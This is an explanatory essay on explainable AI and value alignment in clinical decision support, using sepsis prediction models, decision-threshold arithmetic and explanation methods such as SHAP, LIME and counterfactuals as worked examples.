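# Explainable AI and value alignment in clinical decision support, for the patient, the hospital and the health system

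## Explanations and values in clinical decision support

A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians or patients a risk estimate, an alert or a recommendation about care. Older systems match a patient's details against a stored body of medical knowledge. Newer ones use models trained on the records of earlier patients, and many of these models are too complicated for anyone to read directly. Clinicians and patients want to know why a system gave its output, and explainable AI is the field that works on this problem. They also want the system's recommendations to fit what they care about, and this problem is usually called value alignment.

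### What three people need to know about one sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) estimate that adults in the United States have about 1.7 million hospital stays for sepsis a year, and cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But early sepsis looks like many other conditions, and giving antibiotics to everyone who might have it would cause side effects and breed resistant bacteria. "The problem with sepsis is that we just don't know," an emergency doctor told Elish (2023), who studied the introduction of a sepsis tool in a hospital.

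One of the most widely used tools of this kind is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records. It gives each adult patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. The first version, released in 2018, was a regression formula with fixed weights, and several independent evaluations found that it performed poorly. The second, from 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first.

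A doctor who sees that her patient has scored 30 cannot read it as a 30% chance of sepsis, because the scores do not convert directly into probabilities. The same score also means different things in different hospitals. Wong and colleagues calculated the score at which the second version would detect 60% of sepsis cases in each of four US health systems. This threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 30 is well above it at Michigan but below it at Emory. At both, most patients above the threshold did not have sepsis (13% did at Michigan and 25% at Emory).

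She also needs to know what raised the score. The first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation limited to scores from before treatment began. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, fell from 0.62 to 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

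A hospital board has to decide whether to turn the model on, and an explanation of one patient's score won't help much with that. The board needs local accuracy figures and an estimate of the work the alerts will create. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising within the next 12 hours. Such figures depend heavily on how one counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, but counting every prediction separately gave roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. The model also has gaps that no accuracy figure shows. It gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and this affected 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

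Health ministries, and the federal agencies that do the same work in the United States, want to know whether sepsis models save lives across a population, but nobody can say with much confidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, notes that the mortality evidence comes from non-randomised studies. One of them, on a different sepsis model, reported an 18.7% relative reduction in hospital deaths among patients whose care teams confirmed the alert within three hours. But teams probably respond faster when patients are visibly ill or when shifts have enough staff, and both affect survival on their own.

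Official bodies disagree on how to define sepsis, which is a further problem for the ministry. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of the Epic model in the background across 198,494 patient encounters at nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and scored it against three definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters that count as sepsis | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research and model development | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
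| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

Every row uses the same patients and scores, and only the definition of sepsis changes, which more than doubles or halves the number of cases. A hospital that quotes 0.94 and a researcher who quotes 0.89 are therefore both correct. But the definition that gives the higher figure also gives a lower proportion of correct alerts. At balanced alert thresholds, 6.8% of the patients above the threshold had sepsis by the quality-reporting definition, compared with 11.4% by the research definition.

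### Explanation and value alignment are separate things

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, define explainability as the characteristic of a system that lets a person reconstruct why it produced a given prediction. They distinguish a general explanation, which tells users how the system reaches its conclusions overall, from an individual one, which tells them which facts mattered for this patient. Doctors have a general explanation for a blood test because they know its chemistry, but nobody can explain why a particular sample came out as it did. For a model that people can read directly, both explanations come from the model itself. For other models, developers use a method that computes an approximate explanation after the fact.

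Value alignment means making a system's recommendations fit the values of the people it is meant to serve. In *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon divide this work into three parts: developers have to identify the relevant values, settle the conflicts between them, and translate the result into instructions for building and using the system. None of these tasks requires anyone to see how the model works internally.

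A decision support system can explain its recommendations well without reflecting the patient's values. Amann and colleagues mention systems built to maximise survival, and patients who care more about reducing suffering than living longer. Such a system might recommend an aggressive treatment to one of these patients and explain its reasons fully and accurately, citing his age, the stage of the disease and the survival rates of similar patients. He could follow every step, but the treatment would still be wrong for him because he would rather suffer less than live longer.

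Sepsis Watch, the tool in Elish's study, is the opposite case. Duke University Hospital uses it to spot sepsis early. It runs on a deep-learning model that no doctor can interpret, but almost everybody in an emergency department shares its purpose. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2019) draws on the Duke project to argue that interpretability is a limited route to accountability, and that hospitals can achieve accountability by other means. The title refers to the fact that doctors have always treated a body they only partly understand.

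Amann and colleagues would not accept this as a general policy. They examine the main principles of medical ethics and conclude that each requires explainability. Their strongest argument concerns consent. If a recommendation came from an opaque system and the patient later asks for the reasons, the doctor has none to give. They also argue that doctors' long use of treatments whose mechanism they did not know is no excuse for going without an explanation where one is possible. That argument is fair as far as it goes, but theirs is a conceptual analysis and the Duke paper describes one project, so the disagreement remains open. It depends largely on whether explanations help the people who receive them.

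### Whose decision was it?

Explanation and value alignment are connected in one way, because a doctor can object to the values in a recommendation only if she can tell what they are.

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, separates three questions that people tend to group under "responsibility". Accountability is about who should take the blame, answerability is about who can justify what happened, and attributability is about whose decision it was, in the sense of whose values it expressed. When a careful doctor makes a cautious diagnosis, the caution is hers. Zeiser says that an attributability gap opens if a tool's built-in values significantly influence a decision and the person using it has not endorsed them as her own. A doctor in this position may well be liable for the order she signs, but it reflects values she has not endorsed. On his view, even if the software happens to weigh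 risks as she would, the decision still isn't fully hers unless she knows that it does.

One example is a breast cancer system that uses physicians' past decisions to predict which therapy a clinician would choose. Doctors can read its probabilities as recommendations. The past decisions involved value judgements about how to weigh side effects against the chance of a cure, but the next doctor sees only a number describing what her colleagues tend to choose.

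When a doctor disagrees with a system, the cause may be a factual error or what Zeiser calls a value disagreement. An example of a factual error is a sepsis score that is high because the patient's heart is racing, when the doctor knows that it is racing from the pain of a broken hip. In a value disagreement, the doctor accepts the facts, and perhaps the probability, but weighs them differently. She may agree that there is a 15% chance of sepsis and still think that another night of needles and drips is not worth it for a frail man who has asked for peace and quiet. A better model would fix only the factual error. An explanation can help the doctor work out which kind of disagreement she has.

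Zeiser himself warns against expecting too much from current explanation methods. He borrows an example from medical imaging, where a heat map shows which part of a scan influenced the output, but the doctor still has to work out whether it was reasonable for that part to matter. Similarly, a list showing that lactate, age and breathing rate raised a sepsis score doesn't show how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics the designers were willing to accept to catch one case early. Where possible, Zeiser prefers models that users can understand from the start. If the system's values do differ from the doctor's, understanding this doesn't remove the conflict, and either somebody has to adjust the system or the doctor has to overrule it.

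Zeiser thinks a bare risk score avoids only some of these value judgments, even though it recommends nothing. Someone must first choose what to predict, which data to use and what counts as fair performance across groups. The three definitions of sepsis illustrate these choices, as does the alert threshold, which determines how many false alarms a hospital accepts for each case it catches.

One objection is that doctors constantly rely on other people's judgement, for example when they use the results of drug trials they did not run. Zeiser grants this, but replies that choices in machine learning often rest on developers' intuitions that nobody writes down, whereas science has more formal methods. This reply is only partly convincing, because many clinical guidelines also contain judgement calls that few doctors have looked up. He is more convincing when he says that ownership of a decision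 comes in degrees, and that how much of it we should want depends on the decision.

### Four principles and three levels

Medical ethicists most often describe the values at stake using the four principles of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Autonomy is the patient's right to make informed choices about his own care. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm him, whether by mistake or by excessive treatment. Justice requires equal access to the benefits of medicine, without unjustified discrimination. The four principles have no fixed ranking, so the doctor has to weigh them herself. For example, an early dose of antibiotics might save a patient with sepsis (beneficence) but only harms a patient without it (nonmaleficence), and the doctor has to decide before she can tell whether her patient has sepsis.

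People also weigh values differently depending on whether they are deciding for a patient, a hospital or a health system. In one person's care, typical values are autonomy, relief from suffering and privacy. In a hospital's practice, safety, accountability and a manageable staff workload become more prominent. In a health system, which sets rules and allocates resources for a whole population, people argue about justice and the efficient use of money. Values at these levels can conflict over a single prescription. Antibiotics "just in case" may be a sensible choice for one patient, but prescribing them this way across a country speeds up resistance for everybody.

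Victor and Bélisle-Pipon give some idea of how crowded this territory is. They screened 2,568 studies on AI, health and moral values, kept 115, and found 44 distinct conflicts between values. The articles discuss about 100 different values in all, with trust the most common. The conflict that came up most often, in 16 papers, was between accuracy and transparency. They sort the conflicts into three kinds:

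- **Personal:** one person holds two values that the technology can't both satisfy. Someone with dementia may want a navigation aid that keeps her safe and also leaves her free to wander.
- **Interpersonal:** different people or groups want different things. A radiologist might care most about seeing how a model works, and the patient about whether it is right.
- **Definitional:** people use the same word for different things. "Health" can mean the absence of disease or the ability to pursue one's goals.

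Disagreement between patients and conflict among one patient's own wishes need different remedies. Adjustable settings allow a system to accommodate two patients who disagree with each other, but they do not help a patient who wants two incompatible things.

### Which values designers have studied

Value sensitive design, introduced by Batya Friedman and colleagues in the 1990s, is a method for building human values into technology from the start. Designers first identify the values at stake and where they might conflict, then study what the affected people think, and finally examine how features of the technology support or hinder those values.

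Value sensitive design seems well suited to clinical decision support, but hardly anyone seems to have used it there. In *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh searched PubMed for work from 2022 to January 2024. They found 819 publications and considered 70 in full. Only nine qualified, even though they accepted studies that used elements of the method without naming it. Six of the nine identified values. Only two examined the context of use, and only those two addressed prototypes.

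In one of the two studies closest to the sepsis case, intensive-care staff helping to design a display for a patient-instability score said they would be wary of giving the score much weight until it had proved trustworthy. The other study examined a model that predicts death so that doctors know when to discuss a patient's wishes for future care. The study found five points at which the values of patients, clinicians and designers conflicted, and the design team responded by making clear that the prediction was only for that purpose.

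Most of the nine studies dealt with values that matter to individuals or to professional practice, above all trust. Long and colleagues say one study represented organisational values; it was about a stress-management app for employees of a Swiss insurance company. Their example for societal values is a sexual-health chatbot for young people in India. Neither study is about running a hospital or allocating care across a country.

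Nine papers from one database are limited evidence, and hospital committees may well consider values without calling it design. But a separate search had a similar result. According to the trade publication HealthExec, Jennifer Gibson and colleagues at the University of Toronto retrieved around 12,700 papers on the ethics of AI in health for a review and analysed 103 of them. That literature focused on diagnostics, precision medicine and robots at the point of care, and was "largely silent" on public and population health.

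## Finding the value judgements in targets and thresholds

A clinical decision support system contains value judgements even if its designers never discussed values. Anyone who builds or evaluates one should start by listing where those judgements enter. In a risk model, they enter through the prediction target (the quantity the model learns to predict), the training data and the decision threshold (the predicted risk at which the system alerts or recommends action). In a language model, they also enter through the instructions people give it and the human feedback developers use to train it. Ghassemi and Mohamed (2022), in *Machine learning and health need better values*, would start the list earlier, with the choice of what to research.

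### From a kidney equation to GPT-4

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) begins with a formula that most doctors know, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which uses the level of creatinine in the blood to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. It is a simple regression equation that hardly anyone would call AI. Its developers fitted it mostly to Black and White participants, so nobody knew how well it worked for other groups. They aimed to match a more laborious direct measurement as closely as possible. Doctors apply cut-offs to the result, for example to decide who qualifies for a kidney transplant.

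Until 2021, guidelines also recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. This brought the equation closer to the direct measurement. Major hospitals began to object in 2020, partly because the adjustment could delay transplants for Black patients. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy and equity. Putting accuracy ahead of timely transplants had been a value judgement, even though accuracy had looked like a neutral goal.

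A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. The three definitions of sepsis give three different targets, and a model that predicts spending to find people who need care uses cost as a stand-in for need. Training data can bring in values too, as in the breast cancer system that learns from physicians' past choices.

Developers of language models choose which text to train on and what to filter out. Hired contractors then write example answers and rank the model's outputs, and the developers adjust the model towards the outputs that rank highest. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-4. Yu and colleagues point out that asking which values a model contains then means asking whose values they are.

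The main example is growth hormone treatment. An eight-year-old boy is very short, makes almost no growth hormone and has a rare mutation that explains why. Treating him is uncontroversial. A 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height has a peak hormone level of 8 in the standard test, which is below the cutoff for normal in the United States (10) but above the one used in many other countries (7). Two years of daily injections might gain him a couple of centimetres or nothing. He may think even the chance is worth it, while his doctor worries about rare side effects and his insurer has its own view.

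Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the second case three times, telling it to answer once as the doctor, once as the insurance company and once as the boy's parents. They consider it desirable that users can steer a model this way, but leave open how steerable a doctor's tool should be. If a vendor writes the instructions, the doctor may never see them.

### Deriving a threshold

The disagreement over the 14-year-old is partly about facts, such as how much he would grow, and partly about what two centimetres are worth. Medical decision analysis separates the two by giving each outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good or bad the outcome is for somebody. Yu and colleagues trace this approach to the 1950s, citing Ledley and Lusted's *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959). They think people who build medical AI can learn from its way of measuring utilities openly,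 though they don't expect language models to make doctors take up formal decision analysis.

The decision threshold comes out of the same approach. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit the first formal medical versions to Pauker and Kassirer, in papers of 1975 and 1980, and to Phelps and Mushlin in 1988. Suppose that acting on a patient who has the condition brings a benefit B, compared with doing nothing, and that acting on a patient who doesn't have it does harm H. If the patient's risk is p, the expected benefit of acting is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H. Acting is worthwhile when

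pB > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + B) > H, so the doctor should act when

p > H / (H + B)

If early treatment does a sepsis patient nine times as much good as needless treatment does harm, the ratio H:B is 1:9 and the threshold is 10%. At 1:4 it is 20%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a price on either. (When a further test is available, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the second of Pauker and Kassirer's papers, has two thresholds, which separate doing nothing, testing and treating straight away.)

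The formula also works backwards, so it can be used to judge a cut-off that somebody else has chosen. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who orders a prostate biopsy when the risk of aggressive cancer is above 10%. This doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. An American guideline that Dominitz and Manski cite recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. By the same arithmetic, this cut-off implies that the benefit of treating a woman who would develop cancer is about 59 times the harm of treating one who would not.

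Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through a case with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. Their estimates are 95 for a cancer that the model misses, 15 for one that it catches, 5 for surgery on a benign tumour and 0 for leaving a benign tumour alone. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. Two common statistical rules give very different answers on the same data:

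| Rule for the cut-off | Cut-off | Cancers above it | Benign tumours below it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weigh harm against benefit | 6% | 98% | 61% |
| Make the fewest errors in total | 31% | 88% | 85% |
| Use the proportion of cancers in the data | 41% | 83% | 88% |

Choosing the cut-off that gives the fewest errors is a value judgement, because it assumes that a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary operation. That cut-off would miss 12 cancers in every 100, compared with 2 at the 6% cut-off. Convenience can also distort a cut-off. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that when guideline writers choose a memorable number over the best one, patients who fall between the two bear extra risk.

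The 6% figure depends on estimates of harm and benefit, and Wynants and colleagues admit that reliable estimates are rare. The right figure also changes with the setting and the treatment. Where specialists have long waiting lists, a false alarm does more harm because it delays somebody who needs the appointment. To show the effect of treatment, Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally bad side effect. The drug is worth taking at a heart attack risk of 10% or more. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

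The formula also assumes that the predicted risks are right, so that about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the condition. Statisticians call this calibration, and AUROC doesn't measure it. If a software error divided every risk by ten, the model would rank patients as before, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and would probably go home. To apply the formula to Epic's sepsis scores, a hospital would first have to find out what proportion of its own patients at each score have sepsis.

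Doctors have not used the threshold model much. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write in *The threshold model revisited* that its results have often looked implausibly far from what doctors do. They suggest one reason is that the original model did not explicitly include how the decision-maker values harms relative to benefits, and they add a weight for this. That seems right, but it also means that no single threshold can be correct for everybody.

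### Comparing two sepsis cut-offs

A hospital that has settled on a ratio of harm to benefit can use it to compare cut-offs, or whole models. The usual measure is net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts, N the number of patients and t the threshold. Since t is H/(H + B), the last term is H/B, the weight of a false alert relative to a true one. A net benefit of 0.02 is equivalent to finding two cases per 100 patients with no false alerts.

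A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. It can set its system to alert at a predicted risk of 10% or 20%.

| Cut-off | True alerts | False alerts | Net benefit if H:B is 1:9 | Net benefit if H:B is 1:4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 40 | 160 | 0.0222 | 0 |
| 20% | 25 | 50 | 0.0194 | 0.0125 |

The top left result, for example, is 0.040 − 0.160 × 1/9. The lower cut-off is better at 1:9 and the higher one at 1:4. The patients, the model and the number of alerts are the same in both columns, so the better cut-off depends on the values the hospital chooses.

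Moving from the higher cut-off to the lower one adds 15 true alerts and 110 false ones, so 12% of the extra alerts are true. The lower cut-off is worthwhile for a hospital that would accept more than about seven false alerts to catch one more case. Two hospitals that agree on all the facts could still want different cut-offs if only one of them would accept that many false alerts.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that using a model beats treating nobody only if the proportion of true alerts is higher than the threshold. The value in the table is zero because 40 of the 200 alerts are true, which is 20%, exactly the threshold at 1:4.

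By the same rule, acting on every alert at Michigan, where 13% were true, makes sense only if the benefit of catching one case outweighs the harm of about seven false alarms. At Emory, where 25% were true, it must outweigh the harm of three. The real minimums are higher, because a true alert brings no benefit if the doctor has already started treatment.

People rarely agree on one exact ratio. Decision curve analysis therefore calculates net benefit across a range of thresholds and plots it as a curve, next to the curves for treating everybody and treating nobody. If one model has the highest net benefit at every threshold a sensible person might choose, the hospital can pick it without agreeing on a ratio. The curves are not easy to read, though. Vickers and colleagues mention a respected epidemiologist who said he had found no more than a couple of people in the world who could explain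 them.

The range of thresholds a hospital uses to compare models can change which one it chooses. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reports a test of a breast cancer risk model tuned to a threshold of 2%. The tuned model did worse than the standard version when scored across all thresholds, but better between roughly 1.66% and 3%, where the decision about preventive treatment falls. A hospital that compared only overall scores would have chosen the standard version, even though it was worse for that decision.

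Net benefit also means little until someone specifies what the alert is for. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death among patients in neurological intensive care. Its decision curves looked favourable, but nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk left hospital alive. A false alarm does little harm if the alert prompts a nurse to check on the patient more often, but it could kill someone if doctors take it as a reason to withdraw life support. The paper warns against using the threshold to limit treatment, and notes that its analysis left out the specific harms of wrongly predicting death.

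### Why feature attribution misses a bad threshold

That model needed the warning even though it was interpretable. Feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it, has the same limitation. For a patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 14%, the explanation might start from an average risk of 5% and add five percentage points for lactate, two for breathing rate and two for age. The system alerts if the cut-off is 10% but not if it is 20%, and the explanation is the same either way because the cut-off is applied only after the model has produced its number. If someone entered 10% when the hospital had agreed on 20%, every explanation would still be accurate, and a doctor checking them would not find the error.

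Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are different tasks. They show that an input can have a large weight in the prediction without affecting the decision. They prefer counterfactual explanations, which identify a set of inputs that would have changed the decision had they been different. An explanation such as "Without the raised lactate there would have been no alert" depends on the cut-off, and it can show the doctor that her patient is close to it. But it takes the cut-off as given, so she still can't tell whether 10% was a sensible choice.

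She needs documentation for that. It should give the prediction target and the reason for choosing it, whose records the model learned from, and what staff should do when an alert arrives. It should also state the cut-off, the ratio of harm to benefit behind it, and who chose that ratio. It should include the numbers of true and false alerts at several cut-offs so that others can apply their own ratio. For a language model, it should also include the standing instructions and a description of the people who gave the feedback.

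Many developers already publish a model card with their model. Yu and colleagues describe it as a summary of the training data, evaluations, intended uses and performance in different groups. This helps readers find the value judgements in the data and perhaps the target, but Yu and colleagues don't mention the cut-off or the reasons for it. Wynants and colleagues say it is also not uncommon for researchers to report the proportion of cases a model catches without giving the cut-off.

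A paper can state the assumption behind its threshold in one sentence, as *Preparing for the bedside* does for a model that predicts postpartum depression. The researchers set the threshold below 50% because they assumed that following up a woman who turned out to be well would do minimal harm at a tolerable cost. A clinic with a six-month waiting list for follow-up could see immediately that this assumption doesn't hold there.

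## Explaining one prediction

A doctor who asks why a system gave her patient a high risk score may want to know which findings raised it, what would have lowered it, or which findings were enough to trigger the alert. Each question needs a different explanation method, and the resulting explanations can look contradictory even when all are correct. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they compute the explanation after the model has made its prediction. The main alternative is to build a model that people can understand directly.

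### Dividing a risk between lactate and blood pressure

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a feature attribution method that calculates how many points each input added to or subtracted from a patient's predicted risk. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, describe SHAP as probably the state of the art.

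An invented sepsis model has two inputs, lactate and blood pressure. It predicts a risk of 5% for a patient with neither high lactate nor low blood pressure, 15% with high lactate alone, 11% with low blood pressure alone, and 29% with both. For a patient with both, the 24 percentage points above 5% are divided between the two findings. High lactate adds 10 points if it enters the calculation first (from 5% to 15%) and 18 if it enters after blood pressure (from 11% to 29%), so its share is the average, 14. Low blood pressure adds 6 points if it enters first and 14 if it enters second, so its share is 10, and the two shares sum to 24.

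With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order in the same way:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the prediction based only on the inputs in the set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, it is always one half.

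The shares don't show how many of the 24 points come from the two findings occurring together, which matters to a doctor. Lactate alone adds 10 points and low blood pressure alone adds 6, so the other 8 come from the combination. SHAP splits those 8 equally, which brings the shares to 14 and 10. A model in which lactate always added 14 points and low blood pressure always added 10 would produce the same explanation for this patient.

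SHAP suits tabular data such as blood tests and vital signs. A model with 46 inputs has about 70 trillion possible sets of inputs, so the software has to use shortcuts instead of testing them all. If the model needs a lactate value to run, the software usually leaves lactate out by substituting values from other patients. This can create combinations of values that no real patient would have.

The starting point is also a choice. It is usually the average prediction in a reference group, and a different group gives different shares. If everyone in the reference group had low blood pressure and normal lactate, the starting risk would be 11%. Lactate would then get all 18 remaining points and blood pressure none. Both explanations are correct, but the doctor needs to know which reference group the explanation uses.

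### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Lactate's 14 points show how much it raised the model's score, not whether it is making the patient ill or whether lowering it would help him. If a doctor could remove lactate from his blood without treating the infection, the score would drop but he would be just as sick. The list can also include treatments. An attribution for the first version of Epic's sepsis model could show antibiotics raising a patient's predicted risk, and stopping them for that reason would be dangerous.

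The best-known example of this problem comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s. It tested whether models could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate system that produced readable rules learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

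Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The project's researchers could have repaired the neural networks, for example by leaving asthma out of the inputs, but they were more worried about patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women received more aggressive treatment, a network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known to look for that error. They chose logistic regression instead, although its AUROC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the networks.

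Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets with a readable additive model:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that converts one input, such as age, into risk points. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, and the model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The model adds the points to a baseline β₀ and converts the total into a probability. One extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. Anyone can look at the curves, and the points that explain a prediction are the same ones the model used to calculate it.

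The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. The additive model had an AUROC of 0.857, slightly better than boosted trees (0.849) and random forests (0.846), which are much harder to read. Its asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and the developers could delete or redraw it. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious for the same reason. Caruana adds heart disease in a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. He believes the neural network of the 1990s had also learned these patterns, but nobody noticed because the rule-based system had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

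A readable model lets people see a pattern, but someone still has to recognise that it is dangerous. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse, but they had no similar knowledge for judging a small jump in risk at age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact.

Whether the asthma pattern needs repair also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) says in lecture slides that the original model is a good one for health insurers. Insurers want to know how many patients die under usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

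Readable models also have limits. In the pneumonia data, heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Readers cannot interpret the model's graph for heart rate unless they know this. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read in full, so they looked at the terms that mattered most for each patient. For one patient these were all drugs, including chemotherapy and steroids, and the researchers inferred that she had a cancer that was responding badly to treatment. The model contains only the association between the drugs and readmission, so a medical expert has to work out the cause.

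### Straight-line approximations and heat maps

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) estimates how the prediction would change if this patient's details were slightly different. It makes many altered copies of the patient's data and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME works with any kind of model, and people use it on tables, text and images.

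The copies are random, so two runs on the same patient can give different explanations. A linear formula also fits badly if the model isn't close to linear around that patient. Suppose the predicted risk stays flat until lactate reaches 4 and then jumps, and the patient's lactate is 3.8. If the copies differ from him by no more than 0.1, LIME will give lactate no weight. If they vary more widely, it will give lactate a large weight. How widely they vary is a setting that few doctors will see. Di Martino and Delmastro describe several attempts to make LIME more stable, including DLIME, which replaces the random copies with a cluster of similar patients from the training data.

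The usual explanation for a prediction from a scan is a heat map. One common type measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel. A heat map can show that a model is relying on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray. It is less useful when the coloured area covers the tumour, because the doctor still can't tell whether its size, edge or density mattered.

Heat maps can also look convincing when the model has learned nothing. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that explanation methods gave intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models. Developers can check for this by replacing the model's weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the image and tells the doctor very little about the model.

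### What would have changed the alert, and what was enough for it

The software finds a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change to the patient's data that would move the prediction across the decision threshold. An abductive explanation is a set of findings that guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the other inputs. The set is minimal, meaning that the guarantee fails if any finding is left out.

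Both depend on the threshold, unlike feature attribution. For the patient with high lactate, low blood pressure and a predicted risk of 29%, the three methods give these explanations:

| Method | Alert at 20% | Alert at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | Lactate 14 points, blood pressure 10 | Lactate 14 points, blood pressure 10 |
| Counterfactual | No alert if either finding had been normal | No alert only if both had been normal |
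| Abductive | The two findings together guarantee the alert | Either finding alone guarantees the alert |

Counterfactuals suit tabular data and are useful to a doctor who wants to know how close the decision was. One prediction often has several counterfactuals, and which is smallest depends on how the developer compares a change in lactate with a change in blood pressure. The search can also return a useless one, such as the patient being ten years younger. "If lactate had been normal" describes a different input to the model, so, like a SHAP share, it is not a treatment target.

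An abductive explanation identifies a set of inputs that guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other inputs take. LIME offers no such guarantee. To establish it, the software has to rule out every combination of the other inputs that could change the decision, which is manageable for small models and very hard for large ones. The guarantee covers only the model's output, so the diagnosis may still be wrong. A related method called anchors gives a weaker result, an if-then rule that holds with high precision among similar cases.

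Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use abductive explanations to measure whether a model relies on the same critical symptoms as doctors. They define a critical property as a combination of findings that is enough for a doctor to make a positive diagnosis. For each patient who has it, they check whether the model also gives a positive diagnosis. If it does, they look for a set of other findings that would guarantee the same diagnosis without the critical property. If such a set exists, they count the case as misaligned.

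They used three public datasets and three simple models: logistic regression, a single-layer neural network, and a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

| Dataset | Critical property | Patients with it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer (569 tumours) | Few concave points in the cell outlines and a low texture score | 180 | The best model, SGD, was aligned in about 14% of cases |
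| Heart disease (303 patients) | A woman with typical angina and no major vessels coloured by fluoroscopy | 37 | Under 6% of cases were misaligned for SGD and about 14% for the neural network |
| Mental health in the technology sector (1,242 people) | Five survey features | 16 | Not tested, because so few people had it |

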